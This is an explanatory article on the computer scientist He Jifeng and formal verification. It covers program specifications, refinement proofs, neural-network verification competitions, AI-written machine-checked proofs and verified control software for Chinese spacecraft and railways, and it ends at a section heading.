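# He Jifeng on trustworthy AI and formal verification

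## He Jifeng's career and the basic concepts of his field

He Jifeng (何积丰, born in Shanghai in August 1943) is a Chinese computer scientist and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His speciality is program correctness, the mathematical study of whether a program does what its designers meant it to do. Since about 2017 he has also worked on the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence, and he heads an expert committee on AI security in Shanghai. The two subjects are related because an AI system is software, and anyone who relies on it needs some way of finding out whether it does what it should. According to 羊城派's *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026), a report from the Guangzhou news app Yangchengpai, he drew the connection himself in a talk on 30 October 2026, arguing that people still have to set the goals and standards for AI and check what it produces. Specialists in program correctness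 have long done this for ordinary programs by writing down exactly what a program must do and then checking the program against it.

### From Fudan to Tongji

He Jifeng graduated in mathematics from Fudan University in 1965 and that year joined East China Normal University (ECNU), also in Shanghai, as a teaching assistant. He kept his position there through long stretches of work elsewhere. In 1980 and 1981 he was a visiting scholar in California, at Stanford and the University of San Francisco. His first large project after that began in 1982, when he led a team that built an office system for handling Chinese characters, with China's first relational database for Chinese text at its core. ECNU made him a full professor in 1986, when he was already spending most of his time in England.

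Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who invented the quicksort algorithm and a logic for proving programs correct, led the Programming Research Group at Oxford and invited He there while visiting China. *何积丰*, an undated Chinese biography, gives 1984 as the year he arrived, while other accounts give 1983. He stayed until 1998.

The early Oxford work was about calculating programs from their goals. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had shown how to work out a program's "weakest precondition", the loosest condition on the starting state that guarantees a desired result. Hoare and He extended the idea from conditions to whole specifications. The "weakest prespecification" is the least demanding description of the part of a program that must come first, given the overall task and a program for the last part. A designer can use it to reason backwards from the goal, one piece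 at a time, and know at each point how much freedom is left.

From 1989 He worked on a European project called ProCoS, short for "Provably Correct Systems". A programmer writes in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates the text into machine code that a chip runs. A proof about the text is of little use if the compiler mistranslates it, so the ProCoS partners, in Britain, Denmark and Germany, set out to verify the whole chain from requirements to compiled code. He worked mainly on the compiler. With Ian Page and Jonathan Bowen, he also showed how to translate programs written in Occam, a language for parallel computing, directly into circuits, with a proof that the translation was correct.

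This led to Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), a framework that treats programs and specifications as logical statements of the same kind. He and Hoare published it as a book in 1998. In a 2002 letter of recommendation, Hoare wrote that all the new results in the book were He's, and that his own contribution was discussing the goals and writing much of the English prose. Letters of recommendation tend to be generous, but Jim Woodcock of the University of York, a leading UTP researcher, has also rated He's contribution as at least equal to Hoare's.

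He Jifeng moved to the United Nations University's International Institute for Software Technology in Macau the year the book came out. His work there included defining a precise mathematical meaning for Verilog, a language engineers use to describe chips before they are made.

Sources differ on when He returned to Shanghai. Some accounts say 2005, the year the Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him. But in its own history, East China Normal University (ECNU) dates the founding of its Software Engineering Institute to January 2002 and names He as its first dean. The biography *何积丰* dates his appointment to 2001, which would fit an institute that opened the following January. These dates may not conflict, since a dean can take up a post before he has finished moving, but 2002 is the safer date for his return to work at ECNU. He was dean until 2019. During those years his research moved towards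 industrial control software, and an ECNU-led project in that area won Shanghai's special prize for scientific progress for 2019, as the Shanghai magazine *Xinmin Weekly* (新民周刊, 2021) reported.

He has long been based at ECNU, but his latest reported appointment is at Tongji University, also in Shanghai, which made him a distinguished professor in 2019. According to *何积丰*, he joined its College of Transportation Engineering. The press still tends to introduce him by his ECNU title. In November 2026, 羊城派 called him a lifelong professor of ECNU, an honour he has held since 2002. Both descriptions could be right. He has also founded an institute in Shanghai that applies AI to large industrial software.

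At 83, He Jifeng still works on both formal verification and AI. His profile on East China Normal University's research portal, *Jifeng He*, lists papers up to 2025. Some continue the Oxford work on the mathematical meaning of programming languages. Others use machine learning to predict traffic flow or plan a mobile robot's movements, and one from 2024 deals with the security of cloud platforms for urban railways.

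### Specification, testing and proof

A microwave oven can illustrate the work people do in this field. Its controller must never let the oven heat with the door open. To make this rule exact, let the variable *door* be either open or closed, and let *heat* be either on or off. The rule forbids the combination of *door* = open and *heat* = on, so there is no doubt about whether a given state of the oven obeys it. This rule is a **specification**, an exact statement of what a system must do and under which conditions.

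It is also a poor specification, because an oven that never heats would satisfy it. It needs a second clause requiring the heat to come on if the door is closed and the user presses start. Such gaps are easy to leave, since whoever writes a specification knows what an oven is for and forgets to write it down.

Now suppose that a programmer writes a controller which reacts to four events:

- When the user presses start, the controller turns the heat on if the door is closed, and otherwise does nothing.
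- When the door opens, it turns the heat off in the same step.
- When the door closes, it leaves the heat as it was.
- When the timer runs out, it turns the heat off.

**Testing** means running the controller on chosen sequences of events and comparing its behavior with the specification. A failed test shows that the controller is wrong, but a passed test shows only that it handled that particular sequence correctly. If any of the four events can come at any moment, there are 4²⁰ sequences of twenty events, about 1.1 trillion, and running them all at a thousand per second would take about 35 years. Testers therefore pick sequences that seem likely or dangerous and hope that the rest are like them.

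**Formal verification** proves that a rule holds for every possible sequence of events. The door rule, that the heat is never on while the door is open, has a short proof. The oven starts with the door closed and the heat off, so the rule holds at the beginning. If the rule holds at some later moment, each of the four possible events preserves it. Pressing start turns the heat on only if the door is closed. Opening the door turns the heat off. Closing the door can't break the rule, because the rule can be broken only while the door is open. The end of the timer turns the heat off. The rule therefore holds after any number of events, so these four checks cover the trillion sequences and all the longer ones.

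Real programs need far more checks than anyone could do reliably by hand, so computers do most of the checking. For example, Feng Sheng, He and others have used Coq to check results about the meaning of Verilog. Coq is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

A failed proof can also be useful, because it can show where a program goes wrong. Suppose the oven has a button that adds thirty seconds to the timer, and the controller stores the number of seconds in a single byte, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Eight quick presses give 240 seconds. The ninth should give 270, but the byte returns to 0 after 255, so the timer shows 14. A tester who stops at eight presses will miss the error. Someone trying to prove that every press adds thirty seconds has to show that the new total always fits in the byte, and will get stuck because totals such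 as 270 do not.

On 4 June 1996, a software error destroyed the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight. Software in its guidance equipment had tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. 何, 单 and colleagues (2018) use the accident as their opening example in *“可信软件基础研究”重大研究计划结题综述*, the closing review of a research programme on trustworthy software at the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC). The first author, 何, is He Jifeng. According to the review, the rocket exploded forty seconds after launch, and the loss was 2.5 billion dollars.

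Testing is still needed because the proof about the door assumes that the variable *door* always matches the real door. In an actual oven, a switch reports the door's position, and that switch can stick. If it sticks at "closed", the oven will heat with the door open even though the proof is still valid. Testers can find this fault by opening and closing the door of a real oven many times.

### What He means by trustworthy software

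The NSFC review covers more than correctness in the sense of the oven proof. 何 and colleagues treat trustworthiness (可信) as a fairly new academic concept that grew out of older ones such as safety and reliability. They call something trustworthy if people can anticipate its behaviour and results as it pursues a given goal, and if the outcome matches that goal. The second condition is needed because an oven that burns the popcorn every time is also predictable. They define software as trustworthy if its behaviour and results always match what people expect and it can continue to provide service when something disturbs it.

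The demand for expected behaviour is the one closest to formal verification. No amount of testing can justify the word "always" for anything as open-ended as a sequence of button presses. A proof can only show that a system meets its written specification, but the definition refers to people's expectations, including those nobody wrote down. Even a flawless proof does nothing to narrow this gap between specification and expectations. The gap is small for an oven, and engineers have had decades to close it, but it can be the source of most of the trouble in a system with thousands of functions.

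Continued service is a separate demand. If the power flickers while the oven is running, a controller that restarts with the heat off and waits for instructions breaks no rule about the door, but the service has stopped. Another controller might keep the service going by resuming heating at once without checking the door, which may break the oven's most important rule. Following the rules and continuing service can therefore conflict, and how much that matters depends on the machine. An oven can switch itself off, and a train can usually brake to a halt. A rocket halfway through its ascent has no such option, so its software has to keep working through the disturbance.

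Two other cases in the review fit this side of the definition better than Ariane does, although 何 and colleagues do not sort them this way. On 1 November 2005, a fault after a software upgrade halted trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. From 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks up a computer's files and demands payment, struck 200,000 computers in at least 150 countries. The definition does not distinguish the accident at the exchange from the ransomware attack, much as the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security against attackers.

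Proof can also help here, provided that the disturbance is in the model. The oven's designer can add a fifth event, "the power fails", which may happen at any moment, and a sixth for the power's return, then prove that the door rule still holds when either occurs. The proof will cover power cuts but not disturbances the designer never thought of, and how many of those there are depends on where the software runs. 何 and colleagues write that software used to run in closed and fairly static surroundings but now has to work on an open internet, where nobody can control or be certain of what other programs will do. They add that developers already release products with many defects, known and unknown. The research they review therefore covers ways to measure trustworthiness and to monitor software while it runs, as well as methods for proving it correct in advance.

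Their definition is purely technical and does not include fairness, privacy or accountability, which some later definitions of trustworthy AI do. AI appears in the recommendations at the end of the review, where 何 and colleagues urge the NSFC to fund a further ten-year programme on the trustworthiness of intelligent software. One of the basic problems they list for the programme is how to combine formal methods with methods that learn from data.

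## What proof can show about programs and neural networks

Hoare and He's *Unifying Theories of Programming* starts from the idea that a program is a relation between the values of its variables before and after it runs. For a variable x, x stands for the value before and x′ for the value after. The assignment x := x + 1, which adds one to x, becomes the equation x′ = x + 1, together with a statement that all other variables keep their values.

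A specification is a relation too. The requirement that x increase is written x′ > x. Checking that the program meets it takes only logic, because x′ = x + 1 implies x′ > x for any initial x. The example comes from *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (2023), which extends the framework to programs with uncertain outcomes. Larger programs are described the same way. "If b, do P, otherwise do Q" means either b is true and P describes the change, or b is false and Q does. "Do P, then Q" means P can lead to some intermediate values from which Q can lead to the final ones.

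### Designs and refinement

Plain relations give wrong results when a program never finishes. An endless loop gives no information about the final value of v, so the natural relation for it allows every value. If the assignment v := 3 comes after the loop, then by the rule for sequences some intermediate value exists and v′ = 3. The theory therefore predicts that the program ends with v equal to 3, although a real computer would never reach the assignment.

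Hoare and He's remedy is a pair of extra variables that are either true or false: ok records that the program has started, and ok′ that it has finished. They then define a "design", written P ⊢ Q, as

(ok ∧ P) ⇒ (ok′ ∧ Q)

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". If the program starts in a state that satisfies P, it will finish, and Q will hold when it does. If P is false at the start, the design promises nothing at all, not even that the program will stop. This deals with the endless loop. Nothing guarantees that the assignment after it ever starts, so the theory no longer predicts v′ = 3.

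A design is a contract between a programmer and a client, as Woodcock and Cavalcanti put it in *A Tutorial Introduction to Designs in Unifying Theories of Programming*. The client makes sure of P and the programmer delivers Q. One contract can replace another if it is at least as good for the client, and the refinement rule, which *Angelic Processes* (2015) gives in an equivalent form, makes this exact. P2 ⊢ Q2 refines P1 ⊢ Q1 when both of these hold for all values:

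- P1 ⇒ P2
- (P1 ∧ Q2) ⇒ Q1

The new contract must cover every starting state that the old one covered, and from those states it must allow only results that the old one allowed. For example, a courier's promise to deliver anywhere in China within three days also satisfies a request for delivery to Shanghai within a week.

Because programs and specifications are the same kind of object, an engineer can refine a rough specification into a detailed one and then into a program, checking each step separately. The "unifying" in the title refers to the wider aim of connecting different theories of programming. Other theories in the same style describe different observations, such as the messages that parallel programs exchange, but refinement is implication in all of them. Hoare and He also describe mappings that carry results from one theory to another, which is useful for a machine whose controller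 mixes several kinds of program.

### A speed limiter

Suppose that a delivery van has a speed limiter. The variable v holds the speed the driver requests, in kilometres per hour, and the limiter must bring it to 80 or less. The specification is the design

v ≥ 0 ⊢ v′ ≤ 80

One programmer writes v := min(v, 80), which replaces v by the smaller of v and 80. The program finishes for every starting value, so its design is true ⊢ v′ = min(v, 80). The refinement rule requires v ≥ 0 ⇒ true, which holds because anything implies "true". It also requires that v ≥ 0 and v′ = min(v, 80) together imply v′ ≤ 80, which holds because the smaller of two numbers is never greater than either of them. This completes the proof, which covers every speed, including fractional ones.

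Another programmer writes "if v exceeds 80, subtract 10". Tests at 81, 85 and 90 give 71, 75 and 80, all within the limit, and every test at 80 or below also passes. At 95 the result is 85, so the van is still over the limit. As with the oven's timer, attempting a proof exposes the error. For v above 80, the proof requires v − 10 ≤ 80, which means v ≤ 90, but the precondition guarantees only that v ≥ 0.

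Changing the precondition to 0 ≤ v ≤ 90 would make the faulty program refine its specification. Whether that change is a reasonable repair or a cover-up depends on whether the driver can ever request more than 90, which logic cannot determine.

The original specification has the same kind of gap as the oven's door rule, because the program v := 0 satisfies it but stops the van. Adding the clause v ≤ 80 ⇒ v′ = v, which forbids the limiter from changing a legal speed, rules this program out. The program with min also meets the stronger specification. People no longer need to do such checks on paper, because *UTP Designs* is a library of the theory's laws for Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Coq.

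### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is also a program, so the notation carries over, although the methods for verifying networks come from other researchers. Many networks are built from units that compute ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

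The crudest method calculates the range of each part separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives [−0.5, 1] for y. This range includes values above 0.6, so the result is inconclusive. It is also far too wide, because y could equal 1 only if x were 1 in one unit and at most 0.5 in the other.

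Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 proves the property. When x is at most 0.5, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x. When x is greater than 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5.

Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a simple linear formula. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Two units give four patterns, of which only two matter here, but with 300 units the number of patterns could have 91 digits. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifying such properties is "NP-hard". No known method therefore avoids explosive growth in the worst case.

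Good tools avoid most of the splitting. In the example, ReLU(z) is never less than z, so y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 for every x. The proof needs no cases because it keeps x in the formula, where it cancels. The leading verifiers compute linear bounds like this one through all the layers and split only where the bounds are too loose.

### How far the tools reach

Developers of these tools have competed every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. For each question, a tool gets a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

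The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. The same tool also won in 2025, with 2,575 answers, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The main track had 16 sets of questions in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the totals are a poor measure of progress.

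The 94% is flattering, too. Nearly a third of the questions concern safeNLP, a pair of tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the figure is 91%. The winner's results on six sets vary widely:

| Question set | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
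| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters, the values a network learns in training, is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its questions are easier because they allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because the transformer design, which language models also use, contains operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties.

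A verifier can also be wrong. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, far more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the makers of the question set had removed most images on which an attack succeeds, and Kaulen and colleagues had warned that the set might therefore fail to expose unsound tools. A program that always answered "proved" would get the same result. Elsewhere in the main track, the judges counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would settle such doubts.

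Even a sound tool usually reasons about exact numbers, while computers round them. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they standardised the software used for checking and set a small tolerance for the output. These changes make the verdicts repeatable, but borderline cases still depend on rounding.

Some developers train networks to be easier to verify, which makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One such network classified 57% of the test photographs correctly, but the winning tool could prove for only 35% that the answer would stay correct under any change of up to 8 steps, on a scale of 255, in each colour value. For changes of up to 2 steps, the corresponding figures for a similar network were 84% and 66%.

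Large language models are even harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proven bounds for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but they cover only individual attention layers, which control how the model combines words, on a handful of inputs. They don't cover what the model writes. Current models are far larger than GPT-2, and the number of possible inputs is another obstacle. A model that reads 50,000 different tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may have to try them all. It proposes restricting the claim to inputs with a structure that logic can describe, such as those following a fixed grammar.

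### From a photograph to a pedestrian

Most of the image questions in the competition concern local robustness. A network is locally robust on a set of inputs if it gives all of them the same answer. The set is usually one photograph plus every image that differs from it only slightly. Some sets are very small. In one, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Local robustness by itself does not require the answer to be right, so a network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust. Starting from a photograph that a person has labelled avoids this problem, but only for that photograph and its near-copies. A proof that a car "recognises a pedestrian" would need a precondition covering every image that shows one, including images taken at night, in the rain, or with the pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. Nobody has a formula for that set, and a formula that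 did define it could itself be used to detect pedestrians, leaving little need for the network.

In a survey from about 2020, *人工智能系统的形式化验证技术研究进展与趋势*, Bu Lei, Chen Liqian and other Chinese researchers in He's field define an AI system as correct if it always reaches the judgement a person would reach. They argue that such systems often lack a specification to verify, because human judgement rests on experience and awareness that nobody can define precisely. He was not an author, though two of the authors worked at ECNU.

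One way around the problem is to use another network to define the images. In the competition's cGAN set, a generator draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the tool tries to prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly for every scene drawn within a small range of settings. This is much closer to what an engineer cares about than changes to single pixels. But the specification now includes the generator, so the proof doesn't cover scenes the generator never draws.

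Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and choose one of five turn advisories. Engineers can use those quantities to specify which advice would be wrong. In 2026, the best tools settled all 186 questions about whether the networks satisfied such properties. A quarter of the answers were counterexamples, showing that a network violated the stated property.

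"Gives honest advice" is even harder to specify than a pedestrian. The safeNLP classifiers handle medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human. Another program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The specification defines a box containing the numbers for a sentence and its rewordings, and requires the classifier to put every point in the box in the same class. A proof can therefore show that the classifier recognises any version of a question that falls within the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof doesn't show that the chatbot will answer truthfully. A specification of honesty would have to identify which statements are true, and which true statements mislead the person asking. For open-ended medical advice, that would require writing down much of medicine.

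### When AI writes the proofs

Proof has long taken a lot of labor, because specialists had to spell out every step for the computer. AI is now quickly reducing that labor. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines in Lean, another proof assistant. Nine days after releasing that proof, the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026), a machine-checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, in some 16 million lines of Lean.

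Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agents. It can be stricter than human readers. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents' work exposed a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification, and that the team had to prove the theorem another way. The mathematician John D. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true even though its published proof was wrong.

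AI is also making verification tools easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write a neural network verifier called vibecheck in two months. It settled 3,108 questions at VNN-COMP 2026 and came second, and none of its answers in the main track were counted as incorrect.

Axiom's agents had a big advantage over anyone verifying a van or a chatbot, because mathematicians had agreed for decades on the statement of the theorem. The kernel only checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file. If someone had mistranslated the definition of a simple group, the kernel would have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. Software seldom comes with an agreed statement of what should be proved. An AI system asked for a program with a proof of v′ ≤ 80 can deliver v := 0, and the proof will pass.

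Tools for verified programming divide the work accordingly. In *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding* (2025), a developer using the name GasStationManager presents a demonstration in which the user supplies the formal specification and an AI writes the code and the proof. A planned extension would let AI translate a plain-language description into the specification. That would save effort, but the user would still have to check that the specification matches what they intended.

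*Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) already uses AI for some of that translation. The method checks software that produces cryptographic evidence that blockchain transactions ran correctly. A language model writes a formal model of each piece of code, and a solver called Z3 checks it. The full system detected 91.6% of the faults in the experiment, compared with 66.3% without the step that repairs the language model's first attempts. Many of those attempts failed because of plain coding mistakes, which are easy to spot because the file won't run. A formal model that runs but describes the wrong behaviour is more dangerous, since Z3 can only check what is in the file.

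Faster proofs can still help people find mistakes in specifications. If checking a candidate takes minutes, an engineer can ask an AI for the most useless program that meets the specification, get v := 0, and quickly add the missing clause. This works well for a speed limiter, because the engineer recognises a bad answer at once, but less well where experts would disagree about the answer.

In an undated talk, *Provably Safe AI*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark described an effort to verify the messaging app Signal and reported success rates for AI-written verified code of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. He expected rapid improvement, and Axiom's results suggest that at least the Lean figure is out of date. Tegmark also argued that people need not deploy powerful neural networks directly. A network could instead write an ordinary program with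 a proof, and people could run the program. For a messaging app or a speed limiter, this avoids having to verify the network. Recognising pedestrians is different, because engineers turned to neural networks after failing to write an ordinary program that did it well.

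## The record of trustworthy software in spacecraft and railways

Spacecraft and railway signals run largely on ordinary programs, which engineers can read line by line without having to define things that are hard to specify, such as what a pedestrian looks like. He Jifeng's group at ECNU has worked on such programs for more than a decade, mainly with the China Academy of Space Technology (CAST), the country's main spacecraft manufacturer, and CASCO, a railway signalling company. This work is the best practical test of his approach so far, though most reports of it come from people who helped develop the tools.

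### The national research plan

The NSFC launched its major research plan on trustworthy software at the end of 2007, and it ran for ten years. In a 2018 review, He Jifeng and colleagues count 102 projects: 73 small exploratory ones, 24 larger ones and five that combined earlier results. They credit the overall design to a steering group of experts but don't list its members. He Jifeng later edited *The Fundamental Research for Trustworthy Software* (2024), a book on the plan's results.

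It gives no total budget either. The NSFC set aside about 33 million yuan in its first call for projects, *重大研究计划“可信软件基础研究”2007年度项目指南* (2007). It planned to give small projects at least 500,000 yuan each and larger ones 2 to 3 million. If later grants stayed at those rates, the 97 projects of these two kinds cost roughly 85 to 110 million yuan, not counting the five combined projects.

The researchers worked on four questions:

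- Measurement and modelling: how can developers put a number on trustworthiness and predict where defects will occur?
- Construction and verification: how can they write requirements, programs and compilers in a way that lets someone check the result? This is He's own subject.
- Evolution and control: how can they monitor software while it runs, and repair or update it without a long interruption?
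- Trusted environments: how can users tell whether an attacker has altered the computer underneath the program?

The goal was to build highly trustworthy core modules of about ten thousand lines of code for spacecraft and a million lines for finance and government services.

One result for spacecraft was a standard for accepting software before launch that used graded marks instead of a general judgement. Railway researchers designed a chip that controls communication between the parts of a train. It replaced foreign products, and one version went into mass production.

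He Jifeng and colleagues conclude that the plan brought China to an internationally advanced level. This is largely the organisers' own verdict, as three of the eight authors worked at the NSFC, which funded the research. Outsiders can more easily check their claim that researchers in the plan found a security weakness in TPM 2.0, an international standard for security chips, and that this led to a change in the standard.

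### From a Word document to a tested program

*FREPA* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2023), which He Jifeng co-wrote, describes a project that the ECNU group began in 2012 with CAST and a maker of aircraft engines. The researchers first taught the engineers general formal notations, confident that these would solve most of their problems. The engineers gave up after three months because they still couldn't express what they knew about spacecraft and engines in the notation. The researchers then made a template for Microsoft Word, where the engineers already wrote their requirements, and a tool that turns the completed template into a formal model.

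In such a model, the control program is always in some mode, such as "slow" or "normal", and repeats its calculations at a fixed interval, for example every 5 milliseconds. Engineers specify the conditions for leaving each mode and the minimum and maximum value of each variable. An engineer who had to enter 255 as the maximum for the oven's timer might well have noticed the problem with the ninth press.

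In an example from Feng and colleagues, an engine in slow mode should switch to normal mode if a rotor's speed is above 200, and to a mode called "beyond slow" if the speed is below 500. At 300, both conditions hold, so the requirements conflict. To find such conflicts, the tool passes both conditions to the solver Z3, which searches for a speed that satisfies both. If Z3 proves that there is none, the two requirements don't conflict at any speed, so this is formal verification on a small scale.

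The requirements for one engine controller filled 128 pages and used 1,200 variables. Diagrams generated from the model helped the team find 99 errors, many of them trivial, such as typing mistakes or variables without an initial value. Manual review of the diagrams helped to find nine logic errors, including three mode changes that could never happen. Running the model exposed other errors. In one case, the requirements specified a more precise number format for engine speed than the real software used, and the small difference grew over thousands of cycles.

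Some requirements concern behaviour over a long time, for example that a spacecraft should settle into a stable position and stay there. No general method can prove this for all such programs, because their calculations are too complex. In *MDM*, Wang, Pu and colleagues (2012), again including He, estimated probabilities instead. They simulated two versions of a spacecraft control system 7,369 times each from random starting conditions, enough to estimate a probability to within about one percentage point. The older version, which had already flown, passed all twelve checks. The updated version failed three, and in one of those, no simulation reached the modes it should have ended in.

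One defect arose because the engineers had moved the system to new hardware, but the design still read a sensor value from the old address. The other was a variable that the program could use before initializing it. The team found both before anyone had built a prototype, although tests on the prototype might have found them too. Simulation is much weaker than proof because it can miss rare faults. A fault that appears in one run out of 100,000 has a 7% chance of appearing in 7,369 runs.

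The similar success that Feng and colleagues report on an engine controller is probably the 2012 spacecraft experiment again. Their figures match those for the spacecraft update: twelve checks, three failures, and final probabilities of 92%, 0% and 27%. One of their checks also concerns a spacecraft's angles.

Engineers can generate tests for finished code from its requirements. In *Generating Test Cases from Requirements*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) did this for 129 requirements of CASCO's automatic train protection, which brakes a train that exceeds its limits. They ran the formal specification to get the expected results, and found 40 inconsistencies between the requirements and the software. Some of these may come from mistakes in the requirements rather than faults in the software.

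Another ECNU tool, *SmartUnit* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2018), starts from the code. It analyses each function, a small unit of a program, and calculates inputs that together cover every branch. Safety standards require such coverage, but it doesn't guarantee correctness. For example, tests at 50 and 85 cover both branches of the faulty speed limiter that subtracts 10, but they miss the fault because both give legal speeds. SmartUnit also gets its expected outputs by running the code, so if the code is wrong, they will be too.

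Engineers can avoid some coding mistakes by generating the program from the checked model. They then have to trust the generator, a problem similar to the one the ProCoS partners faced with the compiler. Reviewers use the scoring standard to grade the finished software. Finding out whether a high grade predicts fewer failures in flight would require records from many missions.

### The Shanghai award and the press figures

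ECNU's *Academician He Jifeng and his team* (2020) records that in May 2020 Shanghai awarded the ECNU-led project its 2019 special prize for scientific and technological progress. 张帼霞, a reporter for the Shanghai news site Kankanews, lists four contributions: a unified theory of modelling; methods of verification, simulation and testing at several levels; assessment under uncertainty; and a set of tools for the whole development process. He Jifeng told the *Xinmin Evening News* (新民晚报, 2020) that control software had to be sharp, like a sword, and that his team made the whetstone. The newspaper reported that the project had produced eleven tools, six of them commercial products, with sales of 150 million yuan over three years.

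*Xinmin Weekly* (新民周刊) reported in 2021 that engineers had used the project's technology in more than 50 space tasks, from the crewed spacecraft Shenzhou-7 to the weather satellite Fengyun-4. It also reported that He's team had worked with CASCO since 2012, and that their technology was in use on Shanghai Metro Line 17 and the light railway in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. An unnamed speaker in the magazine, discussing the software that controls a satellite's orientation, said that He's formal methods cut testing from one or two months to three to five days.

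The technical papers contain related figures, but for different tasks:

| Task | Before | With the tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing satellite control software | 1–2 months | 3–5 days | *Xinmin Weekly* |
| Modelling and checking requirements | 4–6 months | 2–3 months | Feng and colleagues |
| Reviewing requirements | 6–8 weeks | 1–2 weeks | Feng and colleagues |
| Writing tests for one function | about 1–1.5 hours | about 4 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |

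The last row assumes an eight-hour day, since Zhang and colleagues report that a trained engineer writes tests for five to eight functions a day. It suggests that the tool is about a thousand times faster, but that leaves out the functions the tool can't handle. In a sample of aerospace software, SmartUnit ran for about five minutes and fully covered 41 of 54 functions. An engineer would need two or three days for the other 13, compared with 7 to 11 days for all 54, so the tool makes the whole job about four times faster. The magazine's figure implies a speedup of six to twenty times, which is plausible for a stage that consists mostly of writing tests by hand, but not for developing a whole system.

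Feng and colleagues based their figures on a survey of twelve engineers who had worked on the project, and engineers' impressions of time saved are less reliable than time sheets.

### How many failures did the methods prevent?

The deployments show that demanding organisations found the tools useful enough to adopt, but not how many failures the tools prevented, because nobody knows how the same missions and railways would have fared without them. If each space mission had a 2% chance of a serious software failure under the old methods, fifty missions in a row would still go without one 36% of the time. Even a perfect record over fifty missions would be weak evidence that the new methods helped, especially since CAST also tests its software in other ways. CASCO was not a neutral customer either, because it was a partner in the prize-winning project.

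*Automated Requirements Validation for ATP Software* (Miao, Pu and colleagues, 2016) reports a comparison for one early step, checking the requirements for train protection. The researchers found a larger share of the errors than their industrial partner's usual review did, and in less time. This is better evidence than a list of deployments, although some of those errors might have been found later anyway. Researchers could test this by having two teams develop the same controller, one with the tools and one without, and counting the errors that remain at the end.

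*Xinmin Weekly* also reported that deeper problems with timing, nondeterminism and complex control logic still occurred in spacecraft software. A timing error can arise when one part of a program reads a measurement while another part is still updating it. Nondeterminism means the same commands can lead to different results, for example if a message arrives late.

The tools' limits help explain why such problems persist. SmartUnit examines functions one at a time, so it can miss errors in the timing between them. Wang and colleagues' models did not explicitly support parallel calculations. Feng and colleagues write that they still lack useful properties for detecting deep errors, and ten of their twelve engineers complained that properties about behaviour over time were hard to write. The NSFC has since made nondeterminism a central concern of its research plan on intelligent software, according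 to *关于发布面向人机物融合的智能化软件基础研究重大研究计划2026年度项目指南的通告* (2026).

### Why control software was a good fit

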